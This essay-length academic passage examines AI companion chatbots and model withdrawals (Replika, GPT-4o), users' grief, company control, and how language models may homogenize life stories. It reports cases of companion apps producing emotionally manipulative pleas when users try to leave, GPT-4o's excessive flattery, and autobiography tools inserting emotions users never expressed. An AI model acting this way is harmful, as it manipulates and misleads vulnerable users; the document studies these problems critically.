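OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes its withdrawal. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back as an option. The company later explained that some users had needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

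Between those dates, OpenAI made a less visible change. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. A woman who had picked GPT-4o to talk about her divorce might therefore have got replies from a different model when she began to talk about it.

OpenAI had reasons to want people to stop using GPT-4o. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made the model too flattering, and it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. During the GPT-5 launch, the presenters asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

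### Mourning or disappointment

De Freitas and his colleagues tried to find out whether Replika's users were grieving or only annoyed, as people are by most software updates. They asked 120 users to imagine that their Replika had ceased to exist, and then to imagine the same of a pet, a car, a favourite app and other things. On a scale of 100, their expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app or a car as to lose Replika, so "mourning" seems to have meant more to them than disappointment. However, the researchers recruited them through Replika's own forums, so they were probably more devoted than most users.

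To study the real events, the researchers analyzed Reddit posts. The version of their work published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 covers 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each company's update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums, according to the Harvard Gazette. On the Replika forums, it stayed high for 29 of the next 30 days, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also included words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

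Those percentages describe what people wrote, and nobody examined the writers. Contented users also had less reason to post. In the 2024 version of the study, posts with terms related to mental health rose from 4 to 63 after the Replika update, but those 63 were only 0.65% of the total. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that a program had classified as sad and found that 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether. So some users grieved, but we can't tell from the posts what proportion of Replika's users did.

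### A companion, a role or a life story

Users mostly described losing somebody rather than losing part of themselves. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished they could have said goodbye to a chatbot called Hugh. A third user had lost a partner in a creative business.

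Wu collected 61,846 posts under the same hashtag, up to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship. Only 11% mentioned personal support or a history of working together, a category that includes help with study and jobs as well as shared memories. But these people were campaigning to get a model back, so those who feared losing part of their life story might not have said so in their posts.

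Changing the model also doesn't necessarily erase what a user has told it, because products with persistent memory store their notes outside the model. A user could lose GPT-4o's way of replying and keep every note about her sister in London. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, quotes one person who says they and their companion "never lost each other" in the change to GPT-5. Another person in the study grieves because their companions are nothing like themselves on the new model.

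According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), an update in December 2020 wiped the history that Replika companions had built up with their users, sometimes over years, and users wrote about the loss with grief. For some users, such a record is also about themselves. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, a Replika user says that the notes it made in its "diary" let them see who they were from another perspective. If Luka deleted that diary, this user would lose material for a self-narrative, much as they would if they lost a notebook.

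A third kind of loss, between losing a companion and losing a record, is losing the support for an identity. Lindemann observed that some identities last only as long as another person stays in the matching role. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and subscribers could choose "spouse" as its status. Suppose a man had come to think of himself as a husband. The update left his memories alone but removed the responses that had supported this part of his story. He could have stopped being a husband that day only if a chatbot's responses can count as recognition. Otherwise he had never been one, and he lost the ability to believe that he was.

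An update can also change how users see their past with a companion. De Freitas and his colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine different updates. Some imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands more people and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Their mourning averaged 40 out of 100, compared with 21 among those who imagined a companion that had become better at understanding language and 14 among those who imagined no change. Some participants in the first group may have imagined having to reinterpret their past, as a wife does when she learns that her husband has a second family. This is a guess, because the researchers asked only about mourning, loss of identity and the app's value.

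### Cloud-Otto

The philosopher Robert Clowes describes a man who, unlike the users of Replika and GPT-4o, does not notice that something has changed. Clowes starts from an older thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he needs to remember. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so counts as part of his mind.

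Clowes replaces Otto's notebook with an app and calls its user Cloud-Otto. The app's free version swaps his favourite places in New York for tourist sites. Cloud-Otto does not realise that the company has changed anything, so when he opens the app as usual to find out where he likes to go, he follows it to a tourist site.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, the company has altered Otto's memory. Someone who thinks the mind is entirely inside the head can still agree that the company has altered his story, because he will now tell people that he is fond of the Empire State Building. Stealing his paper notebook would have been a more obvious harm, but Otto would have known that it was gone.

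Osler adds that companies can profit from this sort of change, since they mix recommendations and advertisements with the memories they store for people. In the thought experiment, Cloud-Otto could become a different person without anyone wanting him to, because a tourist attraction is worth more to the company than a quiet bench he found in 1987.

In the two episodes, Luka and OpenAI changed how a chatbot responded, whereas Cloud-Otto's app changes what he believes about himself. The switching of models in September 2025 comes closer, because users had to infer it from the replies, but the new model didn't give anybody a false past. Cloud-Otto is so exposed because he consults nobody else. A niece who had eaten sandwiches with him on that bench would notice straight away that the app was now listing more expensive places as his favourites.

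### What companies earn from the conversation

Luka sold subscriptions that let users choose whether their companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. De Freitas and his colleagues give the price as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Users who had bought a lifetime subscription had particular reason to feel cheated in February 2023. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 before the update to 321 after it.

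Companion apps also earn more if people keep talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which produced emotionally manipulative replies when users tried to leave. In one reply, the character protested that it existed solely for the user, and another described the character seizing the user's wrist. In a sample of ordinary people, such replies kept the conversation going significantly longer.

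De Freitas thinks they work because people want to look after someone who seems to need them. A user who is already attached to a companion then has reason to stay for the companion's sake as well as for her own comfort. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a man in Denmark whom it calls Martin. When he tried to end things with a character named Quinn, he got replies such as "Keep me anyway". He knew that a program had generated them, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay.

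The audit doesn't prove that anyone at these companies ordered the pleading. Language models learn from a great deal of romantic fiction, in which partings are often dramatic, and the companies might have failed to stop their models from imitating it. But a company that makes money from long conversations has little reason to look for the problem. If a therapist's clients sobbed and clung to her at the end of every session, her supervisor would ask about it.

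But greed alone doesn't explain the two withdrawals. Luka removed a feature that people were paying for, because a regulator had threatened the company. OpenAI had identified users' emotional reliance as something to reduce, and it removed a model that thousands of them were publicly begging it to keep. Companies weigh engagement against lawsuits, regulators, reputation and presumably the cost of running old models. These concerns have little to do with the individual user, who will find it hard to tell which of them has changed her companion.

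### How people lose human co-authors

People regularly lose human co-authors too, often more completely than they lose a chatbot. A daughter whose mother dies loses the only person who remembers her first words. When a brother stops speaking to his sister, she loses his half of their childhood stories. A therapist who retires should have prepared her clients for it, but they still lose her years of knowledge about them. A chatbot's notes usually come from the user herself, so when a company withdraws it, she loses far fewer memories that she can't supply again than she would if her sister died.

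People can also lose each other suddenly. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* compares the risk of losing someone through a break-up, injury, military deployment or death with the risk of losing a chatbot because the company goes bankrupt, a device breaks or the user can't afford the subscription.

The Replika update resembled dementia more than death, because the companion kept its name and face but behaved like someone else. Psychologists call it ambiguous loss when a loved one is neither fully present nor fully gone, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applies the idea to AI companions. De Freitas and his colleagues cite research in which people thought that a change in someone's moral character or personality threatened that person's identity more than memory loss did, including when the person was a relative with a degenerative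 brain disease. That would explain why a companion that remembered everything but had become cold could seem gone.

Baylis had to work out whether the woman hitting her was still Gloria. But nobody had chosen to make Gloria hit people, and nobody could offer to restore her. Replika's users knew that a company had chosen to change their companions and could change them back, as it offered to do in March.

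### The loss and the power behind it

Some evidence suggests that users treat the loss and the company's power as separate complaints. In the posts that Lai analysed, those that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as the others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. One person wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," which resembles a complaint about a care home turning away visitors more than grief over a death.

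Researchers at the universities of Surrey and Cardiff also surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps. Those who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable in the relationship, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*. They had not necessarily lost anything yet. However, anxious people may simply be quicker to notice who is in control.

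An experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of the change itself from the effect of having no control over it. They randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to four groups. Two groups imagined that an update had made their companion cold, and the other two imagined that it had left their companion unchanged. The researchers told one group in each pair that users could return to the old version. Among people who imagined a cold companion, mourning averaged 51 out of 100 without that option and 39 with it. It averaged 8 among people who imagined an unchanged companion and did not have the option. Some control therefore reduced mourning but left most of it in place. Oddly, people who imagined an unchanged companion mourned more when they had the option to go back, perhaps because the offer made them wonder what the company had done.

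In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger accepts that human relationships also involve change and loss. The difference, she says, is that both sides are invested in a functional human relationship, while neither the AI nor its provider returns the user's attachment. This is true, and it may be why users feel foolish as well as bereaved. But it doesn't explain what went wrong in February 2023, because the companions had been no more invested in January, when their users were content.

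In February, Luka rewrote one side of the relationship from outside it. Outsiders can do this to human co-authors too, up to a point. A clinic can forbid its therapists to discuss a subject, a church can tell its priests what to say about divorce, and a controlling husband can make his wife stop ringing her sister. But the therapist can tell her client about the new rule, bend it, or resign. Priests will apply the church's instruction differently, and some will ignore it. The sister may guess why the calls have stopped and turn up at the door. Luka didn't need its companions' cooperation to change them, and the companions could not warn anybody.

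The difference seems to lie more in the company's power to change the AI than in the loss itself. That doesn't mean companies should never use this power. Nobody can quickly change a family that has spent thirty years telling a woman she is useless. But if a companion is assuring lonely young men that their plans to kill someone are fine, we should want its owner to be able to change it for all of them by the evening. GPT-4o's flattery was a milder version of the same problem, and some people who missed its warmth may have been missing something that agreed with them too readily. Using this power is objectionable when the company gives no notice or explanation and doesn't let people keep what they had put into the relationship.

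### What the rules cover

Regulators have mostly worried about harms other than losing a companion. Italy's order concerned children and data, but it led to a change that hurt adults in other countries, whom the authority had not had in mind. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a user might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It sets no terms for withdrawing a companion. New York's current and forthcoming rules likewise deal with what a chatbot tells people while it is running.

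Laws that make companions safer may also cause more of these endings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues give the example of Character.AI, which barred users under 18 from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old's suicide. They support the ban, but some users described it as "absolute hell". At the time they wrote, no major platform had designed an ending for its companions, so users got silence, an unexplained change or a corporate announcement.

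Advance warning would be a modest start. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research in which people who knew that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026. This was an improvement on August 2025, but less than most of us would expect from a therapist. Lai also suggests archives, continued access to old models, and ways of carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model. An archive would have addressed the 2020 complaint about wiped histories, but it would have done little for Rui's user, who wanted Rui rather than a record of their conversations.

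It is less clear whether companies should offer a way back. De Freitas's experiment suggests they should, since people mourned less when they had one. But Poonsiriwong and her colleagues studied posts about such endings in five Reddit communities and found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to repair their companion, while those who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. Families also struggle to know when to hold on and when, as Lindemann puts it, to let go. On this evidence, a company that temporarily restores an old model should probably announce its final removal date the same day, so that people can decide how to spend the remaining time.

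## Personal essays and autobiographies written with the same few models

Some people now ask a language model to write their life story, or to describe in a paragraph what they are like. They may keep the result, give it to their children or send it to a university, and the company can't take these texts back if it later withdraws the chatbot. If a few models write many of them, the stories could become more alike, and so could the ways people see themselves.

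### An interviewer that also writes the book

In *StorySage*, Talaei, Hippler and colleagues (2025) describe a program that interviews people about their lives and writes their autobiographies as it goes along. Before building it, they talked to a professional biographer and to people who wanted to write about their lives, and showed a prototype to 20 adults, who found invented details in the text and felt it lacked their own voices.

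StorySage divides the work among five "agents", each a language model with its own instructions. The Interviewer asks questions while the Session Scribe notes each memory, with its date and the people involved, and suggests what to ask next. The Planner decides where new memories belong in the book, the Section Writer writes them up, and the Session Coordinator prepares questions for the next session. In the researchers' example, a user called Nick says he was seven when his mother introduced him to his first instrument. The Interviewer searches the stored memories, finds that the instrument was a piano, and asks whether his mother taught him to play it.

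Nick can skip a question, choose the topics for his next session and edit the draft he gets after each one. *GUIDELLM* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier program that gives users less say. It leads every user through the same 23 topics, such as regrets and health, and turns each session into a chapter. The program adapts its follow-up questions, but books with the same chapters could make very different lives look alike. The topics come from an interview protocol by the psychologist Dan McAdams, though, so this kind of uniformity doesn't depend on AI.

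To test StorySage, Talaei and colleagues recruited 28 people through a website for freelancers. Half used StorySage, and half started with a simpler version that had a fixed list of opening questions and didn't let them choose topics or edit the book. Each person did two 15-minute interviews and rated the program, and the second group then repeated this with StorySage. In the first round, StorySage's median rating on a seven-point scale was two points higher for being able to guide the conversation and one point higher for overall satisfaction. With 14 people in each group and several features changed at once, we can't tell which feature made people feel in control.

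Users could choose the topics but couldn't always control the tone. Some noticed that the book described their memories with emotions they had never mentioned. Talaei and colleagues attribute this to the model they used, GPT-4o, which tended to write positively even when given the user's own words. They think this tendency came from training on people's ratings. One woman said the tone didn't feel like her, although another thought the program had written a better biography than she could have.

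Suppose a man tells StorySage that he changed schools at 11 and ate lunch alone for a year, and the book adds that the year taught him resilience. He never said the year taught him anything, but checking the dates and events would not reveal this because they are all correct. He can delete the sentence if he notices it, though he may decide he likes it and start telling the story that way himself.

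If the model describes everyone's lonely years as educational, many autobiographies will share that interpretation. Talaei and colleagues did not compare their 28 participants' autobiographies with one another, so we don't know whether this happened even within that group.

### "Describe me"

Other people skip the interview and ask ChatGPT to describe them from their past conversations. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) examines how a few of them responded to the results. ChatGPT told the blogger Adam Chandler that he was eloquent, reflective and curious, and he remarked that the text sounded like him without being about him. A journalist who wanted a picture of his life first had to explain that he was a writer, not a photographer. When people compared their descriptions on Reddit, one user pointed out that "empathetic, thoughtful,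 occasionally self-critical" applied to basically everyone there.

Some philosophers fear that algorithms will replace people's own efforts to understand themselves. Longo and Kudina reply that users do a lot of interpreting. At first they may enjoy feeling seen for who they are. Then a detail in the model's description seems wrong or empty, and they correct it. Some show the description to other people, who joke about it or disagree. With practice, users learn what to expect from the model. Longo and Kudina draw on Hannah Arendt, who thought a person's identity emerges only in how she appears to others. On this view, a description matters more once other people have responded to it, which is close to Baylis's requirement of uptake.

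This is a good account of the people who post their descriptions online. But people who read a description, believe it and don't post about it leave nothing for researchers to find, so a few blog posts and a Reddit thread can't show how many of them there are.

The Reddit thread also shows how hard it is for one person to notice uniformity. Chandler could tell that his description was generic, but he would have had to compare it with other people's to find out that they had received the same one. Horoscopes have the same effect, though their readers know that everyone born in the same month gets the same text. A woman whom ChatGPT describes as empathetic and thoughtful has more reason to think the words are about her, because ChatGPT had her conversations to work from.

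### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether a model makes people's writing more alike by comparing people who wrote with its help and people who wrote without it. Sixty people in India and 58 in the United States each wrote four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept them by pressing a key.

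To measure how alike two texts are, researchers often have a program turn each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the lists. The score is close to 0 for unrelated texts and close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. When Indians and Americans wrote on the same topic, the average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country. The suggestions moved Indians' writing towards the way Americans write unaided more than they moved Americans' writing towards that of Indians.

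A rise of 0.06 is hard to judge as large or small, so the researchers also trained a program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the leave emails, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them, when guessing "India" every time would have been right for 55%. The email result is based on only one email per person, however.

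The model's first suggestion was always Christmas for a festival and always pizza or sushi for a food. Indian participants mostly ignored these suggestions. Five of the 36 who saw suggestions wrote about Christmas, compared with three of the 24 who saw none. The suggestions seem to have had more effect on how people described their own customs. One participant without suggestions wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. One with suggestions also mentioned lamps, but wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time of happiness and warmth, which could describe almost any festival.

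These texts contain material for a life story, since the festivals people grew up with are part of who they are, but they are not life stories. Participants had to write only 50 words about each topic, for strangers who were paying them two dollars. They might defend their own wording more firmly in an autobiography, or accept more help because the writing is harder. The model is also from 2024. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) found a similar effect in argumentative essays, which were more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI had trained on people's ratings.

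### Admissions essays

University application essays are closer to life stories, because the questions are often about a failure or a period of personal growth. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an analysis by Moon and colleagues of 2,200 such essays, which found that each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay.

This doesn't show that AI makes people's life stories uniform, because GPT-4 had no life of its own to write about. One applicant may write about failing a driving test and another about translating for her grandmother in hospital. A model that gets only the question has to invent an experience, and may well invent similar ones each time. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), which uses 8,685 essays by human applicants, also compares human essays with ones that a model wrote in answer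 to the same questions. We can learn from such comparisons what a model invents, but not what would happen if the granddaughter asked it to improve her draft.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* similarly criticizes most studies for comparing text by AI alone with text by people alone. In a better experiment, researchers would ask applicants for notes about their lives and then have half of them write their essays with a model. If the two halves' notes were equally varied but the essays written with the model were more alike, the model would be responsible.

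*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) cites a survey in which 30% of college applicants said they had used AI to help with their personal essays. A fifth of these, or 6% of all applicants, had used it to produce a final draft. The study found that essays improved after ChatGPT became available, especially those by international applicants. But universities admitted applicants with AI-written essays at lower rates than similar applicants who had not used AI. In an experiment, admissions officers often recognised AI-written essays and gave lower marks to those they suspected.

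This penalty gives applicants a reason to sound like themselves. It could also harm an applicant who wrote her essay herself but writes like ChatGPT, since the officer may not believe that the story is hers. Someone who writes a memoir for their grandchildren faces no such penalty, and the grandchildren may love the book even if it sounds like everyone else's.

### Whether it helps to switch models

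Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, think people mostly can't escape this uniformity by switching models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as one for a motto, and had 25 models answer each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

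*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to the same question are bound to share a subject and some vocabulary. Two people who describe their mothers will both use the word "mother", however different the women are. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

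Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request about time with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in only 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier. The answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also got more varied answers by changing the instructions, which any user can do.

Their most important objection is that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. If a hundred people had to write a metaphor about time, a good many would probably choose a river too. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with people in 13 languages. Human answers had an average similarity of about 0.66, answers from different models 0.75, and answers from the same model 0.86. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language. Switching models therefore adds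 some variety, but less than asking another person would.

The models in these studies answered general requests and had no one's memories to work with. None of the studies measured how alike autobiographies become when people write them with AI, which would be the most relevant evidence. StorySage produced autobiographies, but its researchers did not measure how similar they were.

### Master narratives and counterstories

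Life stories resembled one another long before anyone wrote them with a model. A mother who asks her daughter about settling down is applying the same life script that other mothers use. In the United States, the story of hardship that made somebody stronger is so familiar that people expect it in memoirs and speeches. A human ghostwriter might also have added resilience to the story of the man who ate lunch alone.

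Master narratives can damage people's identities as well as make a book predictable. In *Damaged Identities, Narrative Repair* (2001), Lindemann describes two ways this happens. Other people who believe a demeaning story about a group may deny its members jobs, respect or a hearing. The members may also come to believe the story themselves, and then expect little and blame themselves when little is what they get.

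Lindemann's remedy is a counterstory, which resists a demeaning identity and offers one that deserves respect. The teller first works out which parts of a master narrative shaped the identity and what is wrong with them. Then she retells the story with the morally important details the master narrative left out. Lindemann's main example is a group of nurses planning a day of recognition for nurses at their hospital. As they compare experiences, they begin to replace the picture of nurses as doctors' soft-hearted helpers with one of skilled professionals.

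A model may repeat a master narrative instead of helping someone write a counterstory. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair asks for a moving essay about her career, and the model writes that she never let her disability hold her back. This is kinder than assuming, as some strangers do, that wheelchair users are mentally incapacitated, but it still comes from a master narrative in which disabled people exist to inspire others. It also leaves out what did hold her back. The lift at her office was broken for five months, and she wrote 11 letters before anyone repaired it. A counterstory would focus on the lift and the letters, and would hold her employer responsible.

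The model has no information about the lift unless she mentions it. But it could prompt her to describe what had got in her way at work, or list the stock phrases in its own draft if she asked. Its training data probably include essays by disabled writers who object to being called inspiring, and it could describe these to her, which would be valuable to someone who knows no other disabled people.

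Models seem to need prompting to do this. In the trial of narrative therapy by Feng and colleagues, the program needed more specific instructions to help people find an alternative story. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more variety by changing what they asked for. A woman who already distrusts the word "inspiring" can ask for something else. But if she has come to believe the master narrative, she may think the first draft is lovely, which makes her least likely to request a counterstory when she most needs one.

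A counterstory also has to change how people treat her. The nurses had colleagues who recognised their own experience in the new story and could repeat it to the doctors. A model can help her work out what to say to her manager, but it can't confirm her account from experience, as a colleague who had waited for the same lift could.

### One nudge for a million people

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That figure is a year old and includes people who use it only for practical tasks, such as finding a recipe. If 1% of them discussed their life stories with it, that would be eight million people, far more than any therapist could see.

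A simplified calculation shows why it matters whether writers all have the same adviser. Imagine a scale that runs from stories in which hardship only hurt the narrator to stories in which it made her stronger. Advice can nudge a story in either direction. Suppose first that a million people each consult a different human adviser, and that the advisers' nudges are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the nudges follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1, and their average size, ignoring direction, is about 0.8.

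Many people's stories change a lot, but the average story hardly changes because the individual changes nearly cancel out. If each person's story gets an independent nudge with a standard deviation of 1, the average of *N* nudges has a standard deviation of 1/√*N*, which is 0.001 for a million people.

Now suppose that all million people consult one model, which nudges every story by 0.2 towards strength. Each nudge is much smaller than a human adviser's would typically be. But because the nudges all go the same way, they don't cancel, and the average story moves by 0.2, about 200 times as far as before.

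The first case assumed that human advisers are independent, which makes the difference seem like one in kind. Real advisers have seen many of the same films and heard the same sayings about hardship making people stronger. Suppose this gives any two advisers' nudges a correlation *r* of 0.04, too weak to notice by comparing two advisers. The variance of the average nudge is then *r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*. For a million people that is 0.04 plus about 0.000001, so the standard deviation is about 0.2.

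We can explain the result by splitting each adviser's nudge into a part that comes from the shared culture, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a part that is the adviser's own, with a standard deviation of about 0.98. The individual parts are much larger, but they cancel out across a million people, while the shared part remains.

| Who gives the advice | Average size of one person's nudge | Typical shift in the average story |
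|---|---|---|
| A million independent advisers | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| One model | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A million advisers who share a culture | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A slight cultural bias can therefore move the average story as far as one model that advises everybody. So AI is not the only shared influence on millions of life stories, and on this measure it differs from human advisers in degree. But the numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how correlated human advisers really are or how far a model nudges a story, so we can't tell from this calculation which influence is stronger. The two may also add up, because a model that learned from a culture's books will often lean the same way as its people. In Agarwal's experiment, though, the model leaned towards a culture other than the Indian writers' own.

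The calculation also shows that a model can move everyone's story without making the stories more alike. If every story moves by 0.2, the distances between them stay the same. Stories become more alike if the model pulls them all towards the same point, as the suggestions about Diwali seem to have done, or if it replaces advisers who would have pulled them in different directions. If people's stories would vary with a standard deviation of 1 without advice, independent advisers who add equal variation raise this to √2, or about 1.4. It falls back to 1 if everyone replaces their adviser with the model. A woman who consults ChatGPT as well as her sister keeps the variety that her sister adds, but she loses it if she consults ChatGPT instead.

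Competition between models could reduce the shift. If ten equally popular models each shifted their users' stories by 0.2 in unrelated directions, the average story would typically move by only 0.2/√10, or about 0.06. This holds only if the models' biases are independent, and the similarity between different models' answers is a reason to doubt that they are.

Personalisation helps less than we might expect. Suppose a model with persistent memory nudges every user's story by the same 0.2 towards strength, plus a personal amount that averages zero across users. One story becomes funnier and another more forgiving, and two users who compared theirs wouldn't see much in common, but the average story still moves 0.2 towards strength.

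Personalisation can reduce that shift only if it changes the part that everyone shares. Talaei and colleagues suggest that a future system could offer several phrasings and learn from the writing samples a user prefers. It might then learn that the man who ate lunch alone doesn't look for lessons in bad years, and leave that year as he described it. If it learned only that he likes short sentences, it would still add that the year had made him resilient, but in a short sentence.

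## The arguments for a difference in kind and the replies

If the members of a culture share even a slight bias, they can shift millions of life stories about as far as one popular model can. Someone who thinks AI differs from human co-authors only in degree can make the same argument about AI's other features by finding people who already have each one.

### The argument from precedent

In full, the argument runs:

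1. Each alleged difference between AI and human co-authors has a human precedent, so in each respect AI differs from people only in degree.
2. If AI differs from people only in degree in each respect, it differs from them only in degree overall.
3. Therefore, AI differs from human co-authors only in degree.

The features said to set AI apart have human precedents. Churches and advice columnists have long reached millions of people. A mother may remember her daughter's childhood for fifty years, longer than any chatbot has yet remembered a user. Therapists earn their living from conversation and say little about themselves. Master narratives made life stories alike long before ChatGPT did.

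*Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* concludes that AI companions do more than extend the role-play that fans of books and films have always enjoyed. Its survey of 344 Character.AI users found addictive use, confusion about boundaries and people replacing human company with characters. But the survey included only Character.AI users, so it can't show that fans who role-play with one another have fewer of these problems.

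Luka's power over its companions is a more difficult case for the first premise, because a church depends on its priests to cooperate, while Luka didn't need cooperation from its companions. Someone defending the premise could reply that obedience comes in degrees, and that Luka's companions are like priests who always obey. That reply works only if a companion that can't disobey still counts as obeying.

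### When a combination changes the rules

Even if every feature has a precedent, the second premise looks false. Suppose a café owner pays a man to bake bread. He might choose his own hours, work in his own kitchen and sell to other cafés too, or he might work the hours she sets, in her kitchen, for her alone. Each of these conditions is a matter of degree, and changing one may make no legal difference. But in many countries, if enough of them change together, the law treats him as her employee, and she then owes him things like paid holiday.

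Garnett (2023), in *Ghost-written lives*, gives a similar moral example. A woman he calls the Doting Wife puts her husband's interests far above her own, and her husband puts his own interests first too, so nobody looks after hers. Garnett thinks this makes the marriage unequal, and exploitative if the husband goes along with it. Her devotion would be fine if her husband were equally devoted to her, or if she were looking after a baby or a relative with dementia, who couldn't return it.

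Some users of AI companions may be in a similar position. A woman who stays in a conversation for her companion's sake gives time to a product whose maker also wants her to stay. If nobody at the company considers whether staying is good for her, her position is as bad as the Doting Wife's. A diary doesn't return her attention either, and a gym also profits when she renews her membership, but neither combines these two features as the companion does.

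A combination of differences in degree can change which moral rules apply, which is the second meaning of "difference in kind". But those rules would apply to anyone with the same combination. If a therapist remembered every session for life, took calls all night, earned more the longer her clients stayed and had no supervisor, we would want strict rules for her too. Critics of AI also have to explain which features combine to cause which harm, rather than just list five differences.

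### Three forms of reciprocity

A chatbot might still differ in kind in the first sense, by being unable to act as a co-author at all. The usual argument is that the relationship is one-sided. Many human relationships are also one-sided, but in different ways.

| Who | Each helps write the other's story | Can answer for what they do | Has something at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Changes her parents' story, but can't tell it | No | Yes |
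| Person with advanced dementia | Still contributes, but less and less | No | Yes |
| Therapist | Helps with her client's story, but gets little help with her own | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Helps with the user's story, and may have an invented past | No, though its company may have to | Apparently not, though its company does |

Everyone listed in the table except the chatbot has a life that can go well or badly. If a co-author must have something at stake, a chatbot can't be one in the full sense, however well it asks questions.

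The table's comparison is imperfect because infants and people with dementia mostly have their stories told by others, so what they lack may not matter in the same way as what a helper lacks. But Granny helped to hold her son in his identity even after she could no longer answer for what she did, so a helper doesn't have to be answerable.

It is less clear that a helper needs something at stake. Children learned to recall events with help from researchers who had no lasting stake in the children's lives. The researchers had lives of their own, but it is hard to see how that improved their questions.

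Having something at stake seems to matter more for recognition than for help. When an old friend says that you behaved well in your divorce, her judgment means something partly because she would have told you if you hadn't, and might have lost your friendship by doing so. A chatbot can also say that someone behaved badly, as GPT-4o did when researchers told it to, but it has no friendship to lose. This argument for a difference in kind is good if other people's recognition is part of who a person is, but it fails if other people only cause changes in our stories. Its weakest premise is therefore that a co-author has to give recognition, rather than just material and ideas.

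### Julie and her chatbot Navi

The feminist philosophers who developed relational accounts of identity wrote mainly about mothers, children and friends. Other feminist scholars, in science and technology studies, ask how people become who they are through animals and machines as well as other people. In *Beyond humanism*, Holohan and Müller (2024) use this work to defend people who form relationships with chatbots.

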